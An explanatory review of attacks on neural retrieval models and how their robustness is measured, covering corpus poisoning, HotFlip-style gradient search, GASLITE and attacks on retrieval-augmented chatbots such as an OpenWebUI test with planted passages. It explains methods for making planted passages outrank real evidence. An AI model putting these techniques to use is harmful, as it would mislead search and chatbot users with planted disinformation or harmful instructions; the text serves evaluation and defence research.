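# Measuring the adversarial robustness of neural retrieval models under white-box and black-box attacks

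## What is a neural retrieval model, and how can it be attacked?

A neural retrieval model is a neural network that ranks texts by how well they match a query. These models are used in web, product and document search, and they find the passages on which many chatbots base their answers. They learn from examples which texts belong with which queries, so they can match a question about heart attacks to a page that mentions only myocardial infarction. Anyone who can add or edit texts in the searched collection can exploit this learned scoring, because a passage worded to suit the model can rank first whatever its content. Adversarial robustness is how well a model's rankings hold up against such passages. Researchers measure it by attacking the model, either with access to its weights (a white-box attack) or without it (a black-box attack).

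### From query to ranked list

Most systems search in two stages, because the most accurate models are too slow to run on millions of texts. *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (Nogueira and Cho, 2019) describes a pipeline in which a fast method first fetches perhaps a thousand candidates, a slower model rescores them, and the top ten or fifty go on to whatever produces the answer. The first stage often passes on fewer candidates, such as the 100 used in the evaluation in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026).

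The traditional first stage is BM25, a keyword formula that adds up a weight for every word the query and document share, adjusted for how often the word occurs and how long the document is (*Injecting the BM25 Score as Text Improves BERT-Based Re-rankers*, 2023). A dense retriever compares vectors instead. One encoder turns the query q into a vector E(q), a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and an encoder (often the same one) turns each passage p into a vector E(p). The system returns the k passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. It computes the passage vectors once, in advance, so a search requires one run of the model on the query and a lookup. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) established the design with a retriever that beat BM25 by 9 to 19 percentage points in top-20 retrieval accuracy. Late interaction,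 the approach of *ColBERT* (2020), sits between the two stages. It encodes the query and document separately, but keeps many small vectors for each and compares those.

Developers usually train a dense retriever with contrastive learning. The model receives a query, a relevant passage and a number of irrelevant ones, and training adjusts the weights until the query scores higher with the relevant passage than with the others. The irrelevant passages are ordinary text, so training doesn't cover strings that no person would write, and attackers have made considerable use of such strings to manipulate the model's scores.

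"Closest" can mean two things. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it grows with the length of the vectors as well as with their agreement in direction. Cosine similarity divides out the lengths and keeps only the angle:

cos(q, p) = E(q) · E(p) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(p)‖)

When a model scores passages by dot product, an attacker can raise a passage's score by making its vector longer. Suppose the query is at (1, 0), an ordinary passage is at (0.9, 0.1) and a planted passage is at (3, 3). The dot product is 0.9 for the ordinary passage and 3 for the planted one, so the planted passage ranks first. Under cosine similarity, which ignores length, the scores are 0.99 and 0.71, and the ordinary passage ranks first. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, found a similar effect in real attacks, where passages optimised against dot-product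 models had far longer vectors than ordinary text.

A reranker encodes the query and passage together instead of separately. Nogueira and Cho joined them into a single input for BERT, a language model from Google, and trained it to output the probability that the passage is relevant. This lets every word of the query interact with every word of the passage, but the system can prepare nothing in advance and must run the model on each pair. Reordering BM25's candidates this way raised the score on a standard web search test from 16.7 to 36.5 out of 100. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is one divided by the position of the first relevant passage, averaged over queries, with anything below tenth place counting as zero. Newer rerankers build on large language models. For example, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, ask the model whether the passage is relevant and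 compute the score from the likelihoods of "yes" and "no" as the next word.

### What an attacker can do, and why

An attacker can insert a new passage into the collection or edit an existing one. Inserting is easy when the collection draws on Wikipedia, Reddit, public code or the open web. Most attacks promote a text in the rankings. Some demote one, for example to hide a rival's page or an unwelcome fact, but this requires a way to change that text.

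*Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, separates retrieval attacks, which bring a document onto the shortlist from outside it, from ranking attacks, which move a document that is already there. In a two-stage system, a planted passage has to get through both the retriever and the reranker, so a high success rate against one doesn't show that the attack would succeed against both. When the reranker is tested alone, the passage is already on the shortlist, and when the retriever is tested alone, the results don't show where the reranker would place the passage.

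The oldest motive for attacking a retrieval model is web spam. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in the tutorial *Robust Information Retrieval*, illustrate keyword stuffing with a hotel page that repeats "best resort" and "Washington" to match a query for the best resort in Washington. Keyword stuffing still works on neural models. In *PRADA*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) overwrote part of each target text with words from the query, and a BERT reranker ranked 93.1% of the documents and 99.5% of the shorter passages higher. Attackers need subtler methods mainly to avoid detection. A spam filter at its most lenient setting caught 81% of the stuffed documents, but only 7.1% of the documents that Wu and colleagues had altered with synonyms instead.

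Attackers may also want to spread disinformation. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) built passages that open with a fixed sentence accusing the government of poisoning people with chemtrails and continue with optimised filler. Ten of these passages put the message among the top 20 results for 59.6% of unrelated test questions. The test used Contriever, a retriever that is unusually easy to attack, so the figure should not be generalised to other retrievers.

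A similar attack can advertise a product. Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and tried to promote it in a collection of about eight million passages, to which they had added 200 passages advertising real brands. Ten plain copies of their advertisement never reached the top ten results for questions about buying a phone. Ten copies with an optimised ending reached the top ten for 76.2% of the questions, about as often as texts mentioning the iPhone (75.0%).

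Planted text is more dangerous when a chatbot reads the search results, because the user may never see it. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this on OpenWebUI, a popular chat application, using the seven Harry Potter books as its reference library. They added ten passages disparaging Harry to the first book, having optimised the passages earlier on web search queries. The application retrieved at least one of these passages for 65% of 20 questions about Harry Potter, and 35% of the chatbot's answers turned negative about him. The disparaging text alone, without optimisation, was retrieved for 5% of the questions and changed no answers. The sample is small, but the optimised passages still worked after the application split the books into its own chunks for indexing.

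### How much the attacker can see

Attacks differ most in what the attacker knows about the target model. An attacker who has the model's weights knows the most and can compute gradients, which estimate how the score would change if any word in a draft passage were replaced with another. One forward and backward pass through the network gives estimates for all possible substitutions, while an attacker without gradients would have to try them one by one.

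An attacker who sees only similarity scores has to work by trial and error. Testing each change to the passage takes a query, but the attacker can tell from the score whether the change helped, even slightly.

Ranked lists reveal less to an attacker than scores do. The attacker can't see a small increase in a document's score until the document moves up the list, and a document below the last displayed result gives no signal at all. Wu and colleagues call this the decision-based setting and regard it as the realistic one for web search engines, most of which show rankings without scores. The attacker can still collect many ranked lists, train a surrogate model to imitate them, and compute gradients on the surrogate.

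An attacker with no access to the target model cannot query it before planting the passage, and can only optimise the passage on another model and hope that it also works on the target. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) test this case, which they call direct transfer, in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*. Wu and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one who can query the target, while Li and colleagues also apply the term to one who cannot. Two "black-box" success rates may therefore describe attackers with very different levels of access.

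White-box access is mostly unrealistic for the web search engines that Wu and colleagues had in mind, but it is often realistic for dense retrievers, because so many operators use open-weight models, which anyone can download. Ben-Tov and Sharif counted seven open models among the ten best on a leading public benchmark, and more than 300 million downloads of one small retriever, MiniLM-L6, by February 2025. Open models can also match proprietary ones in quality. The largest of the open-weight embedding models that Zhang and colleagues released in June 2025 scored 70.58 on a multilingual benchmark, ahead of 68.37 for Google's proprietary Gemini Embedding.

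The attacker still has to know which model the target runs. Default settings make this easy to guess. OpenWebUI, for example, ships with MiniLM, and Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked it in that default configuration. An operator who fine-tunes a model privately or rents a closed one limits the attacker to one of the lower levels, unless the weights leak or somebody extracts a good copy. An operator who runs the model themselves always has its weights, so they can test it at the highest level regardless of what outsiders can see.

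### The recurring datasets

The same few collections appear in nearly all of the experiments:

- MS MARCO holds about 8.8 million web passages and real users' search queries. Its makers fetched the top ten results from the search engine Bing for each query and had people mark the relevant ones, on average about one per query.
- Natural Questions pairs questions that people typed into Google with answers from Wikipedia. The version that Zhong and colleagues attacked has 2.6 million passages.
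- HotpotQA, with 5.2 million passages, asks questions whose answers combine facts from more than one Wikipedia article.
- BEIR gathers many retrieval datasets, from financial questions to scientific papers, to test models outside their training data. Early dense retrievers often did worse on it than BM25, as Li and colleagues recall.
- TREC Deep Learning adds small sets of test queries to MS MARCO, 43 in the 2019 edition and 54 in 2020. With so few, a single query moves a success rate by about two percentage points.

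### From HotFlip to corpus poisoning

The attack methods came from text classification. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used gradients to choose which characters to change in a news article so that a classifier would assign it the wrong topic. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier label a report on the Soweto township as science and technology instead of world news, with 95% confidence. The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles while changing at most a tenth of the characters, and it clearly outperformed an attack that tried random changes. Most white-box attacks on retrievers still build on this use of gradients.

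A classifier attack changes the model's output while keeping the text's meaning. In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) instead looked for texts with unrelated meanings that a model scores as similar. They took news articles that a BERT-based reranker had placed between ranks 900 and 1,000 for a query and inserted an optimised string containing none of the query's words. This moved 49.9% of the articles into the top ten. A simple HotFlip-style attack moved none of the same articles into the top ten, so testing with that attack alone would have made the reranker look fairly safe.

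Both of these attacks needed the model's weights. In 2022, Wu and colleagues attacked a model using only its ranked lists. They trained a surrogate on the target's rankings, used it to find the most important words in a document, and replaced those words with synonyms, keeping a replacement only if the document rose in the target's ranking. The method raised 96.7% of the documents, counting a rise of even one place as a success, and changed 4.0% of their words.

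Earlier attacks usually targeted one known query or a handful, but Zhong and colleagues targeted all queries at once. In their corpus poisoning attack, they optimise a few new passages on a sample of queries, insert them into the collection, and measure how many unseen queries return at least one of them among the top 20 results. On Natural Questions, 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, were enough to mislead each of the five single-vector dense retrievers they tested for at least half of the queries. Most later work on dense retrievers has adopted this set-up. Retrievers built on large language models now lead the main benchmarks, but Li and colleagues point out that most of the evidence on attacks still comes from the smaller BERT-style models that preceded them.

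## What does worst-case robustness mean for a retriever, and how is it scored?

Attackers look for the passages that work best, so a retriever's worst-case robustness depends on the most successful attack that anyone could mount within stated limits. To define it, an evaluator fixes the collection C, the distribution D from which queries come, the cutoff k and the attack budget. The budget allows at most B passages, each from a set S of permitted texts, for example texts of up to 150 words that open with the attacker's message. The retriever's vulnerability V is the highest success probability over all permitted sets of passages A:

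V = max_{A ⊆ S, |A| ≤ B} Pr_{q ~ D} [ A ∩ Top-k(q, C ∪ A) ≠ ∅ ]

Top-k(q, C ∪ A) is the list the retriever returns for query q after the attacker adds A to the collection. The condition in brackets holds when that list contains at least one planted passage. Worst-case robustness is 1 − V, the share of queries whose results would contain no planted passages under the best attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif state the attacker's goal in this form. ASR@k estimates the probability inside the maximum for one particular set A.

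V can only rise with a larger budget or cutoff k, and can only fall with stricter rules on the text, such as requiring fluent English. Reports of vulnerability should therefore state the budget and cutoff used.

The condition in brackets holds exactly when the attack's highest-scoring planted passage beats the k-th best original passage, because a planted passage reaches the top k when fewer than k original passages score higher. Suppose k is 3 and the top three original passages score 0.91, 0.84 and 0.80. A planted passage then needs a score above 0.80, regardless of the collection's size.

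The definition of worst-case robustness doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. Access to weights and gradients helps an attacker find passages that work, but a successful passage counts just as much if it was found by trial and error.

### Every attack gives a lower bound

Nobody can compute V by trying every text, because BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens (words and word fragments) allows roughly 10^448 different strings of 100 tokens. Ben-Tov and Sharif prove that choosing the best set of passages is NP-hard even in a simplified problem where the attacker may place passage vectors anywhere, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

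Researchers instead run an attack to find one permitted set of passages, then measure how often that set succeeds. V is the maximum success probability over all permitted sets, so this set's success probability can't exceed V, but V may be much higher.

Stopping an attack's search early can greatly underestimate a retriever's worst-case vulnerability. Gupta (2026), in *NONSENSE*, started from 256 characters of punctuation and spaces, proposed changes to one character at a time, and kept a change only if it raised the string's similarity to a known query. After 1,000 proposals, the strings outscored the best relevant passage for 20.5% of queries, averaged over three retrievers and five collections. The rate was 59.1% after 5,000 proposals, 72.9% after 10,000 and 88.6% after 50,000. An evaluator who stopped at 1,000 would therefore have reported less than a quarter of the success rate that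 the same attack reached against the same retrievers after 50,000. For one of the retrievers, BGE-base, the rate rose from 59.1% to 78.3% between the last two checkpoints, so even the final figure may be well below the maximum.

The success rate measured for an attack is a lower bound on the worst-case rate. Li and colleagues call their white-box attack the "worst-case upper bound on attack effectiveness". This is accurate for the attacker's access, which couldn't be greater, but not for the measured rates. Their attack used one search method and passages of 50 tokens, and a better search or a longer passage might succeed more often. Against GTE, a retriever built on a large language model, they measured a success rate of 0% on three collections, which doesn't rule out any worst-case rate. An upper bound requires a mathematical argument that covers every permitted passage, including those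 that no attack has found.

### One query, one concept or all queries

Much of the disagreement between published success rates comes from the choice of D. Ben-Tov and Sharif distinguish three query settings:

- **One known query.** The attacker knows the exact wording of the query and builds a passage for it.
- **One concept.** The attacker targets queries about a subject, such as Harry Potter, and has only a sample of them.
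- **All queries.** The attacker targets whatever users may ask, again with only a sample to work from.

GASLITE, a gradient-based attack, was tested in all three settings against nine retrievers, using MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages. One adversarial passage per known query ranked first for every query tested, on every retriever. Ten passages per concept reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen queries on six of the nine retrievers, averaged over eight concepts. In the all-queries setting, a single passage reached the top ten for 0% of about 7,000 unseen queries, and 100 passages reached it for 5% to 20% on most retrievers.

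The first and last results can both be true of the same model because they measure different things. The 100% is the share of attacks that succeeded when each passage was tested only on the query it was built for. In the all-queries setting, the same few passages are tested on thousands of unrelated queries.

Geometry explains why that is so much harder. Take n query vectors of length one, and let ρ be the average cosine similarity between two different queries. The single passage vector with the highest average similarity to all of them points along their mean, and that average is

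√((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

For one query this equals 1, and for a large number of queries it approaches √ρ. If queries about one concept have an average similarity of 0.6, the best passage can average about 0.77, which may well exceed the score of the k-th best ordinary passage. If unrelated queries have an average similarity of 0.05, the best passage averages only 0.22 and will rank below the k-th best ordinary passage for nearly every query. The attacker can split the queries into groups and build a passage for each, which is why this setting takes a larger budget. Retrievers that score by dot product are a partial exception, since a long enough vector can compensate for a poor match in direction.

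Ben-Tov and Sharif consider the concept setting the most realistic for search manipulation. Someone promoting a phone wants to reach people who are shopping for phones, but can't predict how they will phrase their queries. A retriever that looks safe in the all-queries setting may still be highly vulnerable to this narrower attack. Li and colleagues' low success rates all come from the all-queries setting, so they don't measure how the same retrievers would do against an attacker targeting one subject.

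### Why the test queries must be new

When the attacker optimises on a sample of queries, the evaluator has to score the attack on different ones. Suppose the attacker has 100 sample queries and a budget of 100 passages, and builds one passage for each query. The attack could score 100% on the sample even if the passages never appear for any other query. This rate would overstate the attack's success on D and might exceed V, so it would not be a valid lower bound on V. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore gave the attack half of the queries on each concept and tested it on the other half. The known-query setting needs no split, because the attacker targets only the one query it is given.

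Their results for query stuffing, which copies queries into the planted text, show that success on known queries may carry over poorly to other queries. A passage stuffed with the target query reached the top ten for 31% to 96% of known queries, depending on the retriever. Passages stuffed with sample queries about a concept mostly failed on other queries about the same concept, except on Contriever. Each passage in the second test also had to cover more queries, so unseen wording isn't the only reason for the drop.

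Attacks involve random choices, so results can vary a good deal between runs. Li and colleagues attacked Contriever on MS MARCO with ten planted passages and got an average success rate of 49.0% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 8.1 percentage points. A real attacker would use the passages from the best run, so the average understates the danger. But the evaluator should pick the best run using the sample queries, then score it on fresh ones, or luck will inflate the result.

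### What counts as success

Suppose that an attacker adds one word to a page that ranks 60th for a query. The page rises to 12th place, passing the best passage that human judges had marked as relevant, which sits in 15th. The usual criteria give quite different accounts of this attack:

| Criterion | Result in the example | What it hides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASR@k | Failure at k = 10, success at k = 20 | The position within the top k, and how many planted passages are there |
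| Reaching rank 1 | Failure | Passages in second or third place, which users and chatbots still read |
| Outscoring the best judged relevant passage | Success | Whether the planted text ranks high enough for anyone to see it |
| Rank gain | 48 places | Where the document started and ended |
| Number of edits needed | One word | How conspicuous the edit is, and whether it changes the meaning |

The choice of k in ASR@k can determine whether a retriever looks partly or completely vulnerable. Ben-Tov and Sharif's ten-passage concept attacks missed the top ten for many queries but reached the top 100 for nearly all of them on all nine retrievers. The sensible value of k depends on how the results are used. If a chatbot reads three passages, k should be 3. If a reranker takes 100 candidates from the retriever, an attacker must first reach the top 100.

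Gupta counts an attack as successful when the planted string outscores the best passage judged relevant. This shows directly that the retriever scores nonsense above real evidence, but the string may not rank first. On ArguAna, a collection of debate arguments, the strings outscored the best judged passage for 99.2% of queries on the retriever E5, yet their median rank was 2. ArguAna's queries are themselves arguments from the collection, so the query's own text probably took first place. On questions about Android phones, the strings beat the best judged passage for 67.2% of queries on Contriever, with a median rank of 4, because passages that no judge had marked as relevant still ranked higher. If a retriever ranks the best judged passage very low, such as 300th, a string that beats it may still rank too low to be seen.

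Studies of rerankers often report rank gain and count any rise as a success. In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) attacked documents on a BERT reranker's list of 100 candidates. They inserted one word close in meaning to the whole query into each document, using gradients to choose its position. On 43 queries, 91.0% of the attacks moved the document up, and the average gain was 13.0 places. A white-box version of PRADA, which substitutes synonyms, succeeded in 96.7% of cases, with an average gain of 17.8 places. PRADA is stronger by both measures, but it changed 12.3% of each document's words, against 1.5% for the one-word attack. If the budget allows only one edit, the one-word attack is stronger.

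The averages also don't show which documents moved. Karmakar and colleagues found that documents ranked roughly 40th to 80th were the easiest to promote. A rise from 70th to 57th matters only if another stage of the system has a cutoff between those ranks, because someone reading the first page of results wouldn't see the document at either rank.

When an attack must meet several conditions, its reported success rate depends on which ones are counted. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) planted pairs of documents in a collection of questions and answers about computer security. One document carried harmful instructions, and the other looked innocent and was meant to connect them to ordinary topics. In 50 attempts, at least one of the pair reached the top five results 72% of the time, and both did so 38% of the time. Only 6% of the attempts also kept the documents out of the results for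 most harmless queries.

### How many queries are enough?

Small tests leave a lot of room for chance. Suppose that an attack fails on all 50 test queries. If its true success rate were p, and the queries were independent, the probability of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)^50. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The 95% upper confidence limit on the attack's success rate is therefore about 6%. Lowering the limit to 1% would require the attack to fail on about 300 queries in a row.

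The limit applies only to the attack that was run, and it can be badly misleading if read as a limit for the system. Thornton's experiments with hybrid search, which combines BM25 scores with vector similarity, show this. The original attack optimised the planted documents for vector similarity alone, and against hybrid search it got both into the top five in 0 of 50 attempts. Thornton also tried adding keywords to the documents in 25 configurations, all of which failed. But when Thornton optimised the documents for both scores together, both were among the results in all 25 trials. Overall success, which also required the documents to stay out of harmless searches, was between 20% and 44%, depending on how the system weighted the two scores.

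The last result has its own weaknesses. Thornton ran the joint attack on a sample of 2,000 documents instead of the full 67,941, so the planted texts had fewer competitors. The 25 trials were five scenarios run with five random seeds each, which gives less evidence than 25 independent scenarios would. Even so, the result shows that the failure of two attacks was very weak evidence about what a third could do.

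Independence is a problem in reranking studies too. Karmakar and colleagues computed their percentages from a large number of attacks, with many documents attacked for each of 43 queries. But documents on the same list share a query and a set of competitors, so the uncertainty is closer to that of 43 independent observations than of several thousand.

### The rest of the collection

The poisoning rate, which is the share of the collection made up of planted passages, is a poor guide to how hard an attack is. A planted passage only has to score higher than the k-th best passage for the query, and millions of passages on other subjects offer no competition. Ten planted passages make up about 0.0001% of a collection of 8.8 million, but about 0.3% of NFCorpus, a medical collection of 3,633 documents. The second rate is some 2,400 times higher only because NFCorpus is smaller. The rate is a reasonable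 guide to how hard the planted passages would be to find by random inspection.

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, measured the competition a planted text faces from the original documents. For each known query, they planted one text consisting of a short optimised prefix and a harmful instruction, and counted the attack as a success if the text ranked in the top five. They tested 100 queries on each of eleven collections, and defined the "corpus competition level" as the similarity between the query and the fifth-ranked original document. On MS MARCO, this level averaged 0.82 for queries where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. On NFCorpus, it averaged about 0.64, and the attack never failed.

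These figures are consistent with the definition, since the competition level is the score that the planted text has to beat. Good competing documents made the attack harder but didn't stop it. On MS MARCO and ArguAna, the two most resistant collections, Chang and colleagues typically got success rates above 80% by lengthening the prefix to around 15 tokens.

They found no correlation between a collection's size and the attack's success, but their collections also differ in subject and in the kind of query. Within a single collection, adding documents can raise the k-th best score but never lower it. The same planted passages will therefore do at least as well on a small sample of a collection as on the whole collection, which is a reason to discount results from samples like Thornton's.

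A retriever can look robust on one dataset and vulnerable on another. Li and colleagues planted 50 passages against Linq, another retriever built on a large language model, and reached the top 20 for 0.7% of queries on MS MARCO, 14.8% on Natural Questions and 43.8% on HotpotQA. These datasets differ in both documents and queries, so competition may be only part of the explanation.

### Chunking and reranking

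Real systems often split documents into chunks before indexing them, then rerank the chunks that the retriever finds. The definition still applies if Top-k means the output of the whole pipeline. If the retriever passes K chunks to a reranker, which keeps the best m, a planted chunk can reach the output only if it was among the K. The pipeline's vulnerability at m therefore can't exceed the retriever's vulnerability at K. It can exceed the retriever's vulnerability at m, because the reranker might move a planted chunk from 80th place to third. ASR@10 for the retriever alone is therefore not an upper bound on an attacker's success against the pipeline.

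Existing attacks can nevertheless succeed far less often against a full pipeline. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three published attacks on question-answering systems with six language models. They counted an attack as successful when the system gave the attacker's chosen answer, so the success rates depend on both retrieval and the language model's use of the retrieved text. With a retriever alone, the attacks succeeded for 84% to 96% of questions, depending on the attack, dataset and language model. Adding chunking and reranking reduced this to 12% to 37%.

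Part of the reason is that chunking breaks up the text that the attacker optimised. Nie and colleagues divided the similarity score of a document's best chunk by the score of the whole document. With chunks of 128 characters, or about twenty words, the median ratio was 0.30 to 0.34 for the three attacks. At these ratios, a document that scored 0.90 as a whole would have a best chunk scoring around 0.29.

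They then designed an attack for the pipeline, optimising the text under several chunk sizes and shifted boundaries and against a substitute reranker. The median ratio for 128-character chunks rose to 0.81, and the attack succeeded for 89% to 96% of questions in the full pipeline. Without the reranker in the objective, success in one test dropped from 92% to 56%. The older attacks thus scored low largely because they did not match the pipeline, so their scores were poor estimates of its worst-case vulnerability.

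The same caution applies to a smaller test by Gupta, in which a reranker ranked the relevant passage above the nonsense string in 94.4% of pairs. Gupta had optimised the strings only against retrievers, so the result doesn't show how well strings optimised against the reranker would work.

Some adversarial passages remain effective after chunking even when the attacker didn't plan for it. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's OpenWebUI test, the ten passages disparaging Harry Potter reached the top three results for 65% of questions, even though the application often put them in the same chunk as ordinary text from the novel.

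The 65% is 13 successes out of only 20 questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 85%. The 65% is also a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve against this application, because an attacker who optimised for the application's chunks and typical questions could still use the same ten passages if they found nothing better.

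## How does a white-box attack find an adversarial passage?

A white-box attack starts from a draft passage and changes it a few tokens at a time, using the model's gradients to find changes that help. The attacker needs a score that responds to every small improvement, unlike the success rate. A draft that moves from 60th place to 50th is still outside the top ten, so the success rate stays the same and its gradient is zero. An attacker who can't read the collection also doesn't know what score the passage has to beat.

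Zhong and colleagues therefore maximised a simpler quantity, the draft's average similarity to a sample of target queries, and Ben-Tov and Sharif kept it for GASLITE. For sample queries q₁, …, qₙ and a passage p, it is

J(p) = (1/n) Σᵢ E(qᵢ) · E(p)

An attacker can also use sample queries written by a language model. Ben-Tov and Sharif generated about 250 queries for each concept this way, and attacks optimised on these sometimes did about as well as attacks optimised on real queries.

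### One target vector for many queries

The passage vector E(p) is the same in every term of the sum, so it can move outside:

(1/n) Σᵢ E(qᵢ) · E(p) = [ (1/n) Σᵢ E(qᵢ) ] · E(p) = q̄ · E(p)

Here q̄ is the mean of the query vectors, which the attacker can compute in advance. A passage's similarity to q̄ equals its average similarity to the queries, so the attacker can make one comparison instead of 1,000. The same holds for cosine similarity if the attacker first scales every vector to length one.

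Suppose an attacker targets two queries with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and for each query must beat a different rival passage that scores 0.8. Under cosine similarity, a passage at (0.71, 0.71), the unit vector in the direction of the queries' mean, has the highest possible average score. But it scores 0.71 on each query, so it loses both. A passage at (1, 0) averages only 0.5, but it wins the first query with a score of 1.

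Average similarity is therefore an imperfect measure of success. The example shows that fully maximising it can fail to place the passage in the top k when the queries are too different, although Ben-Tov and Sharif write that doing so guarantees a place. Average similarity is a much better guide to success when the queries are about a single concept. When Ben-Tov and Sharif tracked both quantities during attacks on such queries, the top-ten success rate rose closely with average similarity.

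### Several passages

If the attacker in the example can plant two passages, each one's embedding can match a different query's exactly, scoring 1 and beating the rival's 0.8. With thousands of queries and, say, ten passages, the attacker must choose which queries each passage will target. Zhong et al. and Ben-Tov and Sharif both do this with k-means clustering, which starts with ten initial centres, assigns each query to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its queries, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The attacker then optimises one passage for each group's mean.

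K-means looks for groups whose members lie close together. For two vectors a and b of length one,

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2(a · b)

so a small distance is the same thing as a high similarity. Queries that are similar to one another are also the ones that a single passage can serve well. A tight group also leaves some room for error, because a passage that misses the centre slightly can still score high on most of its queries.

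Choosing the best passages is NP-hard, and k-means only approximates a solution. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared it with other clustering methods and with a greedy method, which repeatedly picks the vector that would reach the top ten for the most remaining queries. K-means did best overall. With fewer than 100 passages, the greedy method was slightly better for some models (by about half a percentage point on MiniLM), but it requires the attacker to know the scores of passages in the collection.

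### Why the dot product rewards long vectors

Under the dot product, one passage is enough to win both queries in the example. The score is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle θ between the vectors:

E(q) · E(p) = ‖E(q)‖ ‖E(p)‖ cos θ

A passage whose vector has length 3 and points in the direction of the mean has the vector (2.1, 2.1), so it scores 2.1 on both queries, compared with the rivals' 0.8. Any length above 0.8 / 0.71 ≈ 1.13 is enough to beat them. Whenever the angle between the passage and query vectors is below 90 degrees, a long enough passage vector beats any given rival.

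One of Ben-Tov and Sharif's attacks targeted the query "Hopalong Cassidy's horse's name" on Contriever-MS, a dot-product version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO. The best real passage, which gives the right answer (Topper), scored 1.97, and the query compared with itself scored 2.36. The adversarial passage, an offensive statement followed by 100 tokens of near-gibberish, scored 4.29. Under cosine similarity, a passage can't outscore the query compared with itself, because that score is already 1, the maximum. On E5, a cosine model, another adversarial passage built for the same query scored 0.976, and the best real one scored 0.905.

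The attacker can only use vectors that some text produces, and models differ in how long those vectors can be. With Contriever, optimisation raised the average score on a known query from 0.46, for the attacker's plain message, to 3.45. With ANCE, another dot-product retriever, the score rose only from 698 to 719. ANCE's last layer normalises its output, which probably leaves little room for longer vectors. Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open why other dot-product models without such a layer also limit vector length.

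### The obstacle of discrete text

Attackers would plant the vector q̄ itself if they could, but they can only plant text. They can't move text towards a target in small steps, because each token has to be a whole entry from a fixed vocabulary. Images are easier to attack because an attacker can make small changes, such as making a pixel slightly brighter.

A simulation by Ben-Tov and Sharif shows how much the need to find text for a chosen vector can weaken an attack. They placed 100 vectors exactly at the centres of 100 query groups, without looking for texts that would produce them. In the all-queries setting, these vectors reached E5's top ten for 47.1% of unseen MS MARCO queries, while the 100 texts that GASLITE found reached it for 9.5%. The simulation isn't a strict upper limit, because the group centres are only good guesses at the best positions, but for this model most of the shortfall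 comes from the difficulty of turning vectors into text.

### HotFlip, step by step

HotFlip makes the search manageable by estimating the effect of every possible swap at once. A neural model first looks up a vector for each token, the token's embedding, and computes everything else from those vectors. The score J is a smooth function of the embeddings, even though the tokens themselves are discrete. Let tᵢ be the token at position i, e(tᵢ) its embedding, and gᵢ the gradient of J with respect to that embedding. If another token w takes its place, the new score is approximately

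J(p with w at position i) ≈ J(p) + (e(w) − e(tᵢ)) · gᵢ

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the score as if it kept changing at its current slope. The terms J(p) and e(tᵢ) · gᵢ are the same for every w, so the attacker can rank the whole vocabulary by e(w) · gᵢ alone, with a single matrix multiplication.

Zhong and colleagues built 50-token passages in up to 5,000 steps of this kind:

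1. Pick a position at random and compute the gradient there.
2. Use the formula to shortlist the most promising replacement tokens.
3. Put each shortlisted token into the draft and run the model to get the exact score.
4. Make the best swap if it raises the score, and start again.

The third step is there because the estimate is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. Suppose the current token has the embedding (0.2, 0.1) and the gradient is (1, −0.5). Three candidates might then compare as follows:

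| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated change in score | Exact change in score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "horse" | (0.9, 0.3) | +0.60 | +0.04 |
| "saddle" | (0.5, −0.4) | +0.55 | +0.21 |
| "invoice" | (0.1, 0.6) | −0.35 | not computed |

The estimate rules out "invoice" with little computation, and the exact scores show that "saddle" is better than "horse". Testing every swap exactly would take about 1.5 million runs of the model per step, since any of the 30,522 tokens in BERT's vocabulary could go in each of 50 positions. Testing only a shortlist of 100 swaps takes 100 runs.

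Skipping the exact check makes the attack much weaker. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) used *TROPT*, their software framework for attacks of this type, to compare 14 search methods on the task of making chatbots comply with harmful requests. One was a bare form of HotFlip that makes the swap with the best estimate without checking it exactly, and it did significantly worse than the other 13. Papers often call both versions "HotFlip", so a report that a model withstood HotFlip should specify which one the attacker ran.

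The starting text made little difference. When Zhong and colleagues began with 50 blank tokens instead of a random passage from the collection, the success rate of ten passages against Contriever on Natural Questions fell only from 98.1% to 95.8%. Longer passages helped, but only up to a point. Against Contriever-MS, 50 passages of 10 tokens each reached the top 20 for 63.5% of queries, compared with 81.6% for 20-token passages and 79.2% for 100-token passages. Results may have stopped improving beyond 20 tokens partly because the number of steps was fixed, so each token in a longer passage had fewer chances to change. GASLITE's similarity scores kept improving up to about 200 tokens.

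The mean-vector formula works only when each text has a single vector. ColBERT keeps many vectors per text and adds up the best match for each part of the query, so an attacker has to score the draft against each query separately. Zhong and colleagues' method still worked on ColBERT to some extent, and longer passages did help here. Fifty passages reached the top 20 for 11.5% of queries at 50 tokens each and for 20.1% at 250 tokens each. The same objective failed against BM25, where the passages with the highest average score just repeated a common word, such as "what" 50 times, and never reached the top 20.

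### The 2025 reproduction

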